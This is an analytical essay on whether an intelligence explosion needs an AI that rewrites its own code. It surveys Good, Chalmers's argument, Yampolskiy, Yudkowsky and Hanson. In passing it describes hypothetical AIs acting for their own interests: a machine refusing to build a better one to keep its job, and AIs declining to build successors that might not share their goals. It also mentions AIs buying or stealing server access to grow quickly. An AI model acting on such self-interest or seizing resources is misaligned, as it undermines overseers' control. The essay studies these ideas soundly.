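# Does an intelligence explosion require an AI that can rewrite its own source code?

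## The argument and the ways a machine could improve machines

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in machine intelligence to far above the human level, in which each generation of AI systems produces a more capable one. Many writers call this the singularity. The argument is that people use their intelligence to design computers and programs, so a sufficiently intelligent machine could do this work too, and the machines it designed could do it better still. Popular accounts often present this as a single program that repeatedly reads its own source code (the human-readable text of a program), finds improvements, and rewrites itself.

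### Good's machine designs other machines

The classic statement of the argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good (1965). In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good concluded that such a machine "could design even better machines", and that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The passage does not describe a machine inspecting or altering itself. The article's introduction also describes machines designing other machines: "Later machines will all be designed by ultraintelligent machines." The philosopher David Chalmers later recast the passage as an argument with explicit premises.

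Good turned to self-improvement a few lines later, as a fallback. He recalled a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He thought this was no great difficulty, because the machine could still gradually change beyond recognition if it kept "acquiring new equipment". Even this form of self-improvement involves adding parts without changing the machine's program.

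Rewriting its own source code would also have been a poor fit for the machine Good had in mind. He expected it to consist largely of an artificial neural network that would learn from experience through positive and negative reinforcement and be taught much like a child. He suggested that designers could build such a machine without fully understanding it. They might not need a detailed theory of meaning, because the network would largely handle meaning if they chose its parameters correctly. They would find those parameters by successive approximation, with a good deal of speculation early on.

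Good (1959) had put the argument more briefly. Once someone designs a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people can set it to designing a better one, and at that point an explosion "will clearly occur". He guessed that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it came near a critical size. If so, the world would go very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. The same paper describes a machine that improves itself, but in a separate discussion of learning. An automaton that could detect when it had found a better way to classify its experiences could reinforce the procedures that led to it, without any response from outside. This is a network adjusting itself as it learns, and Good does not use the idea in the explosion passage some pages later.

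### Where the self-rewriting picture came from

In a 1966 article, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky described a machine that works on itself. Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprints part of the article. To improve itself substantially, Minsky wrote, a program would need "at least a rudimentary understanding" of how it solves problems and a way to tell when a change had made it better. Given a model of its own workings, it could then apply its problem-solving power to itself. Programs at the time could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. Minsky expected a rapid evolutionary process to begin once programs had a genuine capacity for self-improvement, with the machine improving "both itself and its model of itself" (quoted in Yampolskiy, 2015, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*).

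The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy treats Good, Minsky and John von Neumann, who wrote of automata that produce more complex automata, as making similar arguments. The arguments are similar, but they differ in what the machine works on. Good and von Neumann describe machines that produce other machines, while Minsky describes a machine that studies itself and must understand itself. Good's version shares only Minsky's other requirement, that the machine can tell better designs from worse ones, because a machine needs that ability to design other machines too.

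Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its risks, coined the term "seed AI" for an AI built to understand and improve its own design. *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, Yudkowsky's early announcement of a long essay on the subject, describes it as an AI that "can understand and rewrite its own source code". *Seed AI*, a later wiki entry on the discussion site LessWrong, describes a system that rewrites its source code recursively and "without human intervention". On that account, the first version would probably have minimal intelligence and would reach or pass the human level over many rounds of rewriting.

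On his personal website, Yudkowsky also credits Good with the idea that a sufficiently smart AI "would be able to rewrite itself", and so increase its own intelligence in a positive feedback cycle. Good did coin the phrase "intelligence explosion" and describe the feedback, but his passage doesn't mention rewriting. The substitution is easy to miss, which may explain why so many readers take self-rewriting to be part of the original argument.

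### Four routes to a better machine

*Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* criticizes the frequent use of "self-improving artificial intelligence" as "magic words". The criticism is fair, because the term can refer to at least four quite different processes.

A system can edit itself in place. For example, a route-planning program might find a faster way to search a map, overwrite its old search routine with the new one, and keep running. This is the method that Minsky and the seed AI literature describe.

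A system can instead build a successor, as machines do in Good's account of an intelligence explosion. An AI model might write the program that trains a new model and choose the training data. When training ends, the new model is more capable, and the old model's files are unchanged.

An AI could also improve tools or hardware. For example, it could design a faster chip and then run on that chip with its program unchanged. Good's remark about new equipment concerns this kind of improvement, as does his guess that if anyone could build a machine of ordinary human ability, doubling the cost would probably make it ultraintelligent.

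Finally, an organisation can run more copies of a model. If it has a hundred copies working on a research problem and starts nine hundred more, the group gets through more work, even though no single copy is cleverer. Yampolskiy counts instant copying among software's advantages over human programmers, and points out that a human baby needs decades of education to reach adult performance.

Real projects would mix these routes, and editing can be hard to distinguish from building a successor. For example, a program might write a new version of itself to disk, shut down, and restart as the new version. Whether it has edited or replaced itself depends partly on how we describe it. A system has clearly built a successor when the original stays unchanged.

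### What "source code" means for a neural network

The idea of a seed AI fits a program whose intelligence lies in its source code, but present-day AI doesn't work that way. A large language model, which is what runs chatbots and coding assistants, has three parts that people might loosely call its code.

The weights are the numbers that the neural network acquires in training. A large model has many billions of them, and they determine most of its behaviour. Nobody writes the weights; they typically start as random numbers, which a program then adjusts. The program feeds the network text, measures how badly the network predicts what comes next, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After a vast number of these steps the network predicts well, and further training turns it into an assistant.

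That program is part of the training code, the human-readable programs that define the network, feed it data and adjust its weights. A scaffold is ordinary code around the finished model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A simple scaffold might let a model open files, run a test, read the error message and try again.

A competent programmer, or a model that is good at programming, can understand training code and scaffolds by reading them. Anyone who has the weights file can print the numbers in it, but neither a person nor a model can use them to explain, except in fragments, why the system behaves as it does. Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of networks, have traced some behaviours to particular internal patterns, but that is still far short of a readable program. A reader can learn from the training code how the network learns, but not most of what it has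 learned.

The three parts also differ in what happens when somebody changes them. An edit to the scaffold takes effect the next time the program starts and leaves the weights unchanged. An edit to the weights changes the model itself, but engineers usually make such edits by training the model further, without knowing what each change to the numbers means. An edit to the training code has no effect until someone runs the code again, usually to train a new network. A model that rewrites the code used to train it is therefore usually helping to build a successor, even though people might naturally describe this as "rewriting its own source code."

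### Four conditions inside one phrase

"Can read and rewrite its own code" combines four conditions, and a system can meet some of them without the others.

1. Access to read: the system can obtain its own code or weights. A model that people use through a website normally has no way to open the file that holds its weights, which sits on the company's servers.
2. Understanding: the system knows enough about how the code produces its behaviour to predict what a change would do. Yampolskiy offers human beings as a case of access without understanding. People can read their own DNA, which he likens to source code, and they still do not know how it gives rise to their intelligence.
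3. Access to write: the system can alter the code or weights. This can be partial. Yampolskiy asks whether a self-improving system must be able to change every part of itself, or whether some parts, such as its encoded goals and the module that checks new versions, have to stay fixed from one generation to the next.
4. Authority to put the change into use: the altered version becomes the one that actually runs. A junior engineer may write an excellent change to a company's software and still have to wait for a reviewer to approve it. A model that proposes a change to training code is in the same position if a person decides whether to spend the computing time.

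The phrase "without human intervention" in the LessWrong definition is about authority, which has little to do with intelligence. A brilliant system could have no authority over its own code, while a trivial script can have complete authority over its own. A process can also improve a system without understanding it. Ordinary training improves a network by updating its weights millions of times, with no understanding of them.

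### Changing, improving, and improving at improving

Meeting all four conditions would still not guarantee an explosion, because changes come in different kinds. Yampolskiy sorts them into three levels. The first, self-modification, produces no improvement. His examples are software that scrambles its own code to frustrate reverse engineering and computer viruses that alter their appearance to escape detection. Other writers use the term for any change a system makes to its own code, weights or structure, which is the more useful sense here. The second level, self-improvement, makes a system perform better, as when a genetic algorithm tries many variants of a program's settings and keeps the best. But it seldom yields a fundamentally more capable algorithm and soon runs into diminishing returns.

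He illustrates those diminishing returns with a program that makes other programs run faster. If someone runs it on its own source code, the first pass might speed it up by, say, 20 percent and the second by 3 percent, and after a few more passes there is nothing left to gain. The program has improved itself by rewriting its own code, but no explosion follows, so self-rewriting is not enough to cause one.

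Yampolskiy defines recursive self-improvement as a process in which each version of a system must be better than the original at producing further versions. The process could replace the original algorithm with a completely different one several times. In 2015, he knew of no working example. He excludes improvements that a system merely buys, such as more memory of a type it already has, but he counts engineering a faster type of memory. By that standard, running more copies of the system does not count either. This distinction seems less firm than he makes it, because a larger group of copies might find the next good algorithm sooner, which would raise the rate of improvement.

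Yampolskiy is less definite about successors. He asks what "self" refers to if each generation replaces most of the source code. He suggests that such a system is trying to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals, which comes close to building a successor. Yet he classes as only "indirect" today's practice of human scientists using improving software tools to develop better AI, because the scientists themselves are not enhanced. The philosopher Toby Ord's definition of recursive self-improvement, by contrast, explicitly includes successors.

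The question is clearer without the word "self", because a choice of definition cannot settle what an explosion needs. Suppose that machines can do the work of designing machines. One possibility is that each generation can produce a more capable one only if some system along the way reads, understands and rewrites its own code, then puts the new version into use. The other is that every system could stay unchanged while the rise continues through successors, better hardware and more copies. If so, self-rewriting is one route among several, though an explosion could still fail to happen for some other reason.

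## The argument premise by premise

Chalmers restated Good's passage in *The Singularity* (2010) as an argument with numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to name the premise that fails. None of the premises mentions source code. They are short, though, and each rests on a further argument that could still depend on an AI rewriting its own code.

Chalmers uses three labels. "AI" means artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. The argument then runs as follows:

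1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So, before too long, there will be AI++.

Every line also includes the words "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything, such as a nuclear war or a ban, that stops humans or AIs from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers deliberately chose generous limits. He thought "soon after" could reasonably mean "within years", but the argument doesn't require that.

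Premises 2 and 3 are conditionals, so someone can accept either one and still doubt its "if" clause. For example, a person might agree that AI+ would lead to AI++ but think that AI+ will never exist. To refute premise 3, a critic needs a case where machines more intelligent than any human exist for decades and nothing stops them from building better ones, yet no AI++ appears.

Premise 1 concerns AI built by people, and neither of Chalmers's two arguments for it involves a machine that improves anything. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to emulate it, meaning to simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster.

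### From AI to AI+

Chalmers's argument for premise 2 relies on an "extendible method", his term for a way of producing AI that its users can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. If people produce AI by such a method, they will soon be able to extend it, and doing so will yield AI+. The argument therefore doesn't require the first human-level machine to take over the work of improving AI. Given the definition, the only real question is whether the method that first produces AI will be extendible.

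Premise 2 can hold even if the first human-level system does not help build a more intelligent one. Suppose that a company trains the first human-level system in spring, then uses it only to answer customers' emails or switches it off. By autumn the company's engineers have a better learning algorithm and twice as many chips, and they train a second system that is more intelligent than any human.

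Some methods of creating human-level intelligence are not extendible. Biological reproduction is the standard method, and Chalmers observes that getting better at sex would not make our children geniuses. Brain emulation has a similar problem. Adding detail might improve a rough emulation, but once it behaves like the person whose brain was scanned, more accuracy only brings it closer to that person and doesn't make it more intelligent than they are.

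Emulation could still help indirectly. Emulated researchers might work on fast hardware or in large groups, and scientists might learn from them how thinking works, or modify them to be more intelligent. Chalmers therefore needs only the weaker claim that the first method either is extendible or soon leads to one that is. He thinks machine learning and artificial evolution are probably extendible, because people can improve the algorithm and run the process for longer. As Chalmers pointed out in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), a little extendibility is enough, because it only has to get the makers from AI to AI+ and plays no part in premise 3.

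Today's methods look extendible in this sense. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year through better chips (about 1.5 times a year), more spending on them (2.5 times) and more efficient algorithms (3 times). They treat further scaling and new kinds of learning system as possible routes to superintelligence, alongside recursive self-improvement. They don't know whether scaling alone would be enough, and they expect high-quality human text to run short later this decade.

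Whether scaling could produce AI+ also depends on the definition. In *Satori Before Singularity* (2012), the AI researcher Murray Shanahan borrows Chalmers's label but defines it more strictly, excluding any system that people could get just by making human-level AI faster, larger or more numerous. By that standard, the company in the example would need a new idea as well as more chips, though the idea could still come from its engineers.

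An opponent of premise 2 can say that humans are already about as intelligent as a system can be, that we are at a local peak from which it is hard to improve, or that our ability to create intelligence happens to stop exactly at our own level. Chalmers finds none of these very plausible, but he doesn't claim to have ruled them out.

### From AI+ to AI++

Machines become the designers in premise 3, which Chalmers argues for in three steps. He labels the first AI+ as AI₁ and its creator, which can be human or artificial, as AI₀. One system is "significantly" more intelligent than another if it is ahead by at least δ (delta), the gap in intelligence between AI₀ and AI₁. AI₂ is a system that AI₁ creates and that is significantly more intelligent than AI₁, and in general AIₙ₊₁ is related to AIₙ in the same way.

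- If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
- Whenever there is an AIₙ, there will be an AIₙ₊₁, absent defeaters.
- If the sequence never stops, it eventually reaches AI++.

The argument is a mathematical induction, which proves a claim for the first case and then shows that if it holds for one case, it holds for the next. The first step is true by definition. The second requires the substantive claim that if AIₙ is significantly more intelligent than its creator, it can create something significantly more intelligent than anything its creator could create.

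Suppose, using invented numbers, that the human designers score 100 and AI₁ scores 110, so δ is 10. Because AI₁ is 10 points ahead of the humans, it can create a system at least 10 points better than anything they can create. The humans created AI₁, which scores 110, so AI₁ can create a system that scores 120. By the same reasoning, that system can create one that scores 130, and so on.

Chalmers calls the assumption behind this the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument. It only needs to hold for one value of δ, for enough generations to reach superintelligence, and within one class of systems where people can create the first member and members can keep producing better ones.

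The third step depends on how we measure intelligence. A sequence that rises by equal steps on one scale can rise by ever smaller steps on another, such as a logarithmic scale, so Chalmers restricts the argument to scales that roughly match our intuitive judgments. He also suggests treating δ as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, say 100 times. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough to reach that level.

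The premises require only that each system create the next. AI₁ could do this by writing a program from scratch, training a neural network or breeding a population of candidate designs, without changing its own code.

### When the gains shrink

The 49 generations depend on each gain being as large as the one before. Chalmers gives an example in which the gains shrink. A 10 percent increase in intelligence yields only a 5 percent increase in the next generation, which yields 2.5 percent in the one after that, and so on. The gains compound, so intelligence after three generations is 1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025, or about 1.18 times the starting level. The table continues the calculation.

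| Generations | Gain stays at 10% | Gain halves each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 |
| 49 | 107 | 1.21 |

If the gains halve with each generation, the total never gets past about 21 percent above the starting level, even though every system is more intelligent than its creator. A process can therefore fit the popular description of an intelligence explosion, in which each machine builds a better one, and still produce little overall improvement. The fixed gap δ rules this out by definition, because a gain that keeps halving eventually falls below δ and no longer counts as the next step. The dispute is then whether real systems would keep producing gains of at least δ, which Thorstad doubts in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap for recursive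 self-improvement, makes the related point that experimental gains over a limited number of generations don't imply sustained acceleration.

A system that rewrites itself, such as Yampolskiy's program that speeds up its own code, is as vulnerable to shrinking gains as one that builds successors.

### The argument without a single measure of intelligence

Many people doubt that intelligence is a single quantity by which we could rank a mouse, a physicist and a machine. Chalmers therefore gives a second version of the argument that uses only specific capacities. It requires a self-amplifying capacity G, meaning that systems with more of G are proportionately better at creating systems with G. It also requires a capacity H that we care about and that rises with G. Chalmers's example of G is programming ability, and H might be some kind of reasoning.

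The formal version introduces a quantity G′ ("G prime"), where G′(x) is the highest level of G that a system x can give to a system it creates. G is self-amplifying relative to us if two conditions hold. First, we can create a system with more G than we have. Second, among the systems that descend from us, whenever one has more G than another by some ratio, its G′ is higher by at least the same ratio.

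Let AI₀ be us, and let AI₁ have δ times as much G as we do, where δ is now a ratio greater than 1. By the second condition, G′(AI₁) is at least δ times G′(AI₀). Since we created AI₁, G′(AI₀) is at least G(AI₁). So AI₁ can create a system with at least δ times its own G. The same step applies to that system and to each one after it, so absent defeaters, G grows without limit.

H need not rise in proportion to G, as long as a large enough increase in G can produce any given increase in H. If a hundredfold rise in reasoning requires a thousandfold rise in programming ability, then at 10 percent growth per generation it takes 73 generations instead of 49.

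This version shows that an explosion in one capacity need not spread to the others. Programming ability might increase greatly with little change in the ability to make peace. Chalmers expects the link between capacities to be stronger if we include what the systems can create. For example, good designers may not be happy themselves, but they might be good at designing happy systems.

The definition of G′ concerns the systems that x can create, whatever happens to x, so it doesn't require x to rewrite itself. G is also where a reader could most easily assume that self-rewriting is required, because a machine that programs well sounds like one that can reprogram itself.

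### Substituting "rewrites itself" for "creates"

We can test how much Chalmers's argument depends on the word "creates" by supposing that each system rewrites itself to become more intelligent instead of creating a more intelligent system.

Premise 1 is unaffected, but premise 2 loses its support. The argument from extendible methods is about what the machine's makers can do, but now the human-level machine has to do that work alone. AI in Chalmers's sense need only match an average human, and an average human can't improve a state-of-the-art AI system. The machine would need specialist skill, or enough speed and persistence to acquire it.

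For premise 3, the induction needs at least three new premises:

1. Self-access: every system in the sequence has read access, write access and authority over whatever determines its intelligence.
2. Understanding: every system knows enough about its own workings to find a change that raises its intelligence by at least δ. Trial and error might do instead, if the system can reliably tell which trials worked.
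3. Inheritance: each rewritten system still has the access and the understanding, so that it can rewrite itself again.

The proportionality thesis provides none of these. It connects intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems by any means available. A machine might be very good at designing neural networks and training them from scratch, but not know which of its own billions of weights to change. Inheritance is doubtful too, because a rewrite that makes a system more intelligent may also make it more complicated, and the system may not be intelligent enough to understand its new design. A defender could restrict the argument to systems that can always read and improve themselves, as Chalmers allows, but would then have to show that such systems are possible and that people can build the first one.

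Igor Aleksander, commenting on the 2010 article, thought that designing something more intelligent than a human requires complete self-knowledge. Chalmers answered that machine learning and artificial evolution may take a route quite different from human intelligence, in which case designers don't need to understand themselves. He was speaking of human designers, but his answer applies equally to a machine that trains its successor.

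A machine that builds a separate successor needs computing power, training data and time, and someone has to let it use them. It also has to be able to tell whether the new system is better. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and think it could stall any kind of recursive improvement, including improvement without successors. The new system must also be a capable designer, or the sequence ends with it.

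A machine with goals of its own has a further difficulty, because its successor might not share them. A wiki entry by elifland and niplav, *Successor alignment*, defines this as the problem AIs must solve to build more capable successors aligned with themselves. The legal scholar Peter Salib thinks this problem would deter many AIs. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2023), he argues that improved AIs threaten their unimproved originals in the same way that AIs smarter than humans threaten us. In a later comment, posted as petersalib, he argued that a machine that modifies its own code runs the same risk even if it leaves no rival behind, since the modified version may not share the original's goals and would not want to change back.

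Shanahan says in a footnote that an AI's successor could be either a distinct creation or the result of "metamorphosis or self-modification". If we count the rewritten system as something the earlier one created, self-rewriting is a special case of Chalmers's relation. A sound self-rewriting argument would therefore also establish Chalmers's conclusion, but Chalmers's argument could succeed even if no machine ever rewrites itself.

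This is easy to miss in the usual vocabulary. Thorstad introduces the singularity hypothesis as the claim that artificial agents will gain the ability to improve their own intelligence, then quotes Good on machines that design machines. His objections to the proportionality thesis apply to both self-improvement and machines designing machines. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) makes recursive self-improvement the mechanism of an intelligence explosion and argues that it "fundamentally hinges on self-reference". Genewein and colleagues also call the process self-referential, but they mean only that AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, which can happen through a series of different systems. Chalmers's argument would need an extra premise to require a stronger kind of self-reference.

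### Locked out, or unable?

A model's lack of access to the file that holds its weights could count as either a missing capacity or a defeater. It would make a premise false if it counts as a missing capacity, but not if it counts as a defeater, because the premises hold only "absent defeaters".

In a note, Chalmers says that someone with the capacity to do something will do it, given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. Defeaters are therefore either motivational, such as not wanting to create a successor, or situational, such as a disaster. He admits that the line between unfavourable circumstances and a lack of capacity is blurry. A shortage of resources could count as either. He adds that this won't matter much for his purposes, and he is probably right as far as his own argument goes.

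The distinction between lacking a capacity and being prevented from using it matters more for the self-rewriting version. If a model could improve its weights as soon as someone gave it the file, withholding the file is a situational defeater, which whoever controls access can remove. If the model has the file but can't interpret the numbers in it, it lacks the capacity, and better circumstances won't help. The first new premise, self-access, may therefore fail only because of a company's security policy, whereas the second fails if the model doesn't understand itself.

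The relevant capacity in Chalmers's original argument is the ability to create intelligent systems. A model that can't see its own weights but has training code and a large computing cluster still has that capacity and can use it. Losing the cluster would be a more serious obstacle than being unable to see its weights.

Chalmers doesn't count everything that would prevent a singularity as a "defeater", because the conclusion would then be only that there will be a singularity unless something prevents it, which is almost trivial. Diminishing returns, for instance, are a reason to think a premise false rather than a defeater. He expects that if anything stops an explosion, it will most likely be motivation. People may decide not to build AI+, or AI+ systems may see that creating successors is not in their interests.

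### Starting below the human level

The sequence can start with a machine below human level. Chalmers imagines a system far less intelligent than a human that still has the capacity "to improve itself or to design further systems", producing a significantly more intelligent system. If that system can do the same, and so on, the process eventually reaches AI, then AI+, then AI++.

This is close to the seed AI story. The machine has to carry out the steps that people carry out in the first two premises of the main argument, and it starts with less ability than they have. Chalmers's "or" still allows both routes. In the next sentence he calls the starting point a "self-improving system", apparently using the term for both. His theoretical example is the Gödel machine, a proposed program that rewrites its own code when it can prove that the change is beneficial. He also mentions evolution as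 an indirect example, in which less intelligent creatures give rise to more intelligent ones without editing themselves or designing anything.

He doubts that this shortcut is available in practice. Humanity is the clearest case of a system that can amplify intelligence this way, and it isn't obvious that anything less intelligent could do it.

### What supports "soon after"

The induction shows at most that AI++ will come eventually. Chalmers acknowledges that its conclusion leaves out "soon after", so he adds a premise that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the human brain. The later steps should therefore take much less time than the step from humans to AI+. For the timing in premise 2, he relies on the familiar pattern of new computer products soon becoming obsolete.

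Chalmers treats speed separately from intelligence because he stipulates that a machine that merely thinks faster is not more intelligent. He distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which ever faster machines design faster processors in ever less time. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), by the AI researcher Marcus Hutter, draws a similar distinction. Either explosion could happen without the other, but they work well together. Suppose a machine needs two years to produce one that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. If each later step takes the same amount of work and brings the same gains, the next machine takes one year to produce, the one after that takes six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. Chalmers doesn't expect the series to continue forever, since physics limits both speed and intelligence.

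The larger the gain in each generation, the longer each generation can take. Multiplying intelligence by 100 in gains of 10 percent takes 49 generations, so each can take a little over seven months if the process is to finish within 30 years, or about three weeks if it is to finish within three. If every generation doubled intelligence, seven would be enough. To finish within 30 years, each could then take more than four years, which is ample time to build a successor.

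Faster thinking shortens only part of a generation. Genewein and colleagues point out that even digital researchers running at superhuman speed have to wait for large experiments to finish, and that nobody can speed up chip manufacturing arbitrarily. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that one turn of the improvement loop may take months or years, and treats its length separately from the size of the gain. Self-rewriting could shorten the loop, because a system can edit its scaffold in minutes, while training a new network may take months. Someone who expects AI++ within weeks of AI+ therefore has more reason to count on self-rewriting than someone who, like Chalmers, allows decades. But the quick edits would also have to produce large gains, and the system would still have to wait for tests to show whether it had improved.

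## Reasons for and against requiring self-rewriting

Chalmers's premises don't specify how one machine produces the next, but some writers think that an intelligence explosion can't begin until a machine understands itself, or that it would go much faster if a single machine worked on itself. Others have described how machines could keep improving even if none could change its own code.

### Understanding its own design

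In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel name "one absolute prerequisite" for an explosion: an artificial general intelligence (AGI) smart enough to understand its own design. They think an AGI would meet this requirement almost by definition, because it would have the full range of human intellectual abilities, and at least some people will understand its design by the time it exists.

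Not every AGI could start an intelligence explosion. A machine that could do any household job might be no good at AI research, and a world with only such machines would still progress at the speed of human thought. Loosemore and Goertzel therefore date the start of the explosion to the moment when a well-qualified AGI "turns up for work at an AGI research laboratory".

An AI can improve AI systems without being able to rewrite its own source code. It needs skill at AI research and a design to work on, which need not be its own. Suppose a laboratory gives a model the training code for the laboratory's next system. The model proposes a better learning algorithm, and human researchers test it and find that it works. The model has to understand AI design as well as those researchers do, but it doesn't have to change its own files or even know its own design. If a rival company had built the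 model and kept the details secret, the laboratory could still use it to improve systems of a quite different kind.

"Understand its own design" is also ambiguous for a neural network, since its engineers understand the training code but not most of what the weights do. If that is enough understanding, an AI could acquire it by reading the same code and papers as the engineers. If the AI has to be able to explain its weights, it must meet a requirement that human designers have not met, even though they have continued to produce more capable models. Loosemore and Goertzel appeal to what human designers understand, so the weaker reading fits their argument better.

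They don't rely on self-rewriting either. A sceptic might say that even a machine with self-knowledge would find its own software too complicated to improve. They answer that the machine could develop faster hardware instead, which they think is probably the quickest route anyway. Unlike Chalmers, they count extra speed as extra intelligence, and they call it an explosion if machines reach 100 or 1,000 times the human level. At 1,000 times, they suggest, a machine could go from school physics to the theory of relativity in a day. They also expect that a machine would greatly improve its software if it understood it as well as a person could, but they say their case doesn't depend on this.

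Loosemore and Goertzel also treat copying as central to an intelligence explosion, because it could turn one expert AGI into a community of experts. If the first AGI needed a supercomputer, copying would be slow at first and speed up as hardware became cheaper.

Developing hardware takes laboratories and experiments, and some experiments are slow. Loosemore and Goertzel reply that research companies complain about the cost and scarcity of good scientists, not about slow physical processes. They think it would be a strange coincidence if laboratories had run out of scientists and reached the physical limit on the speed of experiments at the same time. This is a good reason to expect that more intelligence would speed up experiments somewhat. But a shortage of scientists today is weak evidence of how fast experiments would go in a laboratory with a million digital scientists, where waiting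 for results might be the main constraint.

They can accept some waiting, because they would still call the rise to 1,000 times the human level "an explosion of sorts" if it took a century. A writer who expects it to take months needs a faster route.

### Why a loop inside one machine might be faster

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) explains why delay matters by describing the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron, is above 1.

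Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late, from the breakdown of fission products, and without them k would have been below 1. If the immediate ("prompt") neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The reactor is a simple case in which the speed of growth depends on both how long each round takes and how much it yields. Yudkowsky doesn't offer it as evidence about AI.

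By analogy, he calls an AI "prompt critical" if it can reinvest its gains quickly, "without the need to build new chip factories first". A better algorithm can run today on existing chips, but a better chip design doesn't help until someone manufactures the chips. If a system found a change every day that made it 1 percent more capable, it would be about 1,400 times as capable after two years, while a new generation of chips might make it twice as capable over the same period. The system would have to keep finding such changes, though, and Yampolskiy's program that speeds up its own code shows how quickly they can run out.

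Yudkowsky mentions two ways an AI could reinvest quickly. It could rewrite its own software, or it could buy or steal access to many more servers, which would leave its program unchanged. His argument is therefore a reason to care about fast reinvestment, and it supports self-rewriting only if that is faster than the alternatives and comparably productive.

Yudkowsky also argues that agriculture, science and computers each helped people make later inventions, but none of them gave people bigger brains, faster neurons or better low-level mental algorithms. An AI could use its gains to improve all three, so he expects its growth to be much faster than humanity's.

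Human brains stayed much the same throughout the economic history that Yudkowsky describes, which is a strong reason to distrust forecasts based on that history. It doesn't favour self-rewriting over successor-building, though, because a series of successors escapes the limit of a fixed brain just as well as one mind that edits itself.

### How little might be enough

Yudkowsky thinks an explosion requires much less than Good's ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses people at everything. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, going through 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms by a rough estimate he cites. Human engineers try far fewer designs and choose them far more intelligently, but they haven't set off an explosion either.

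An AI might still make many more improvements if it were a worse designer than a human computer scientist but searched much more efficiently than evolution. It would also have an advantage over evolution, because it could build something better than itself, which would then apply its greater intelligence to "building future successors". Natural selection, after producing *Homo erectus*, didn't use that species' intelligence to choose the next mutations.

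When Yudkowsky asks how little would be enough for an intelligence explosion, he describes a machine that builds successors. He uses "self-improvement" and "building" almost interchangeably, and the difference doesn't affect this part of the argument.

He also considers that a weak machine may be unable to start the process. Mice, he suggests, would do little better than chance at modifying mice, and repeatedly using a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) to optimise itself doesn't lead to runaway improvement. If AI is like that, people will have to improve the machine until it is good enough at computer science to take over the work. But he thinks that if an explosion is possible at all, an AI equal to John von Neumann, working faster and in greater numbers than any human researchers, would start one. He guesses that the threshold lies somewhere between these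 extremes, though he says this guess mostly reflects ignorance.

A footnote in the same paper connects self-understanding with safety. Developers who want an AI to keep its goals may require it to prove that each change to itself preserves them. The AI would then need to understand itself very well, and meeting this requirement would slow it down. A less careful project could skip the proofs and go faster. On this view, an AI may be able to improve itself without the self-understanding it needs to do so safely.

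### The debate with Hanson

The book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a long exchange in which the economist Robin Hanson disputed Yudkowsky's picture. "Foom" is slang for an AI's sudden rise in ability. One of their main disagreements was whether one system could pull far ahead of all the others.

Yudkowsky asks why the leading country doesn't keep moving further ahead, if knowledge helps people produce more knowledge. His explanation is that knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was growing by about 8 percent a year and Australia's by about 3 percent, because China could easily import what others had already worked out. Chimpanzees, however, couldn't import the genes behind the growing intelligence of human ancestors, so they fell further behind.

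AI systems may or may not be able to use each other's improvements. In Yudkowsky's local scenario, their designs differ so much that an improvement to one system's code is useless to the rest. The leading projects keep their research secret, and a seven-day lead can grow until nobody can catch up. In the global scenario, which is closer to Hanson's view, many similar systems trade algorithms and code, and each gets most of its improvements from the others. An AI that discovers something useful gains more by selling it than by keeping it secret.

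Self-rewriting makes the local scenario more plausible, since the changes a system makes to its own unusual code may be hard to transfer to other systems. But secrecy could have the same effect without self-rewriting, for example if a company used its best model to train a better one and published nothing. And the global scenario can be an intelligence explosion even if no single system races ahead. So the debate bears more on who would lead, and how suddenly, than on whether an explosion needs self-rewriting.

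Yudkowsky leaned towards the local scenario, mainly because he expected very large returns on improving intelligence. But developers of open-source chess programs had made faster progress by sharing algorithms, and this persuaded him that Hanson's scenario was "not completely unthinkable".

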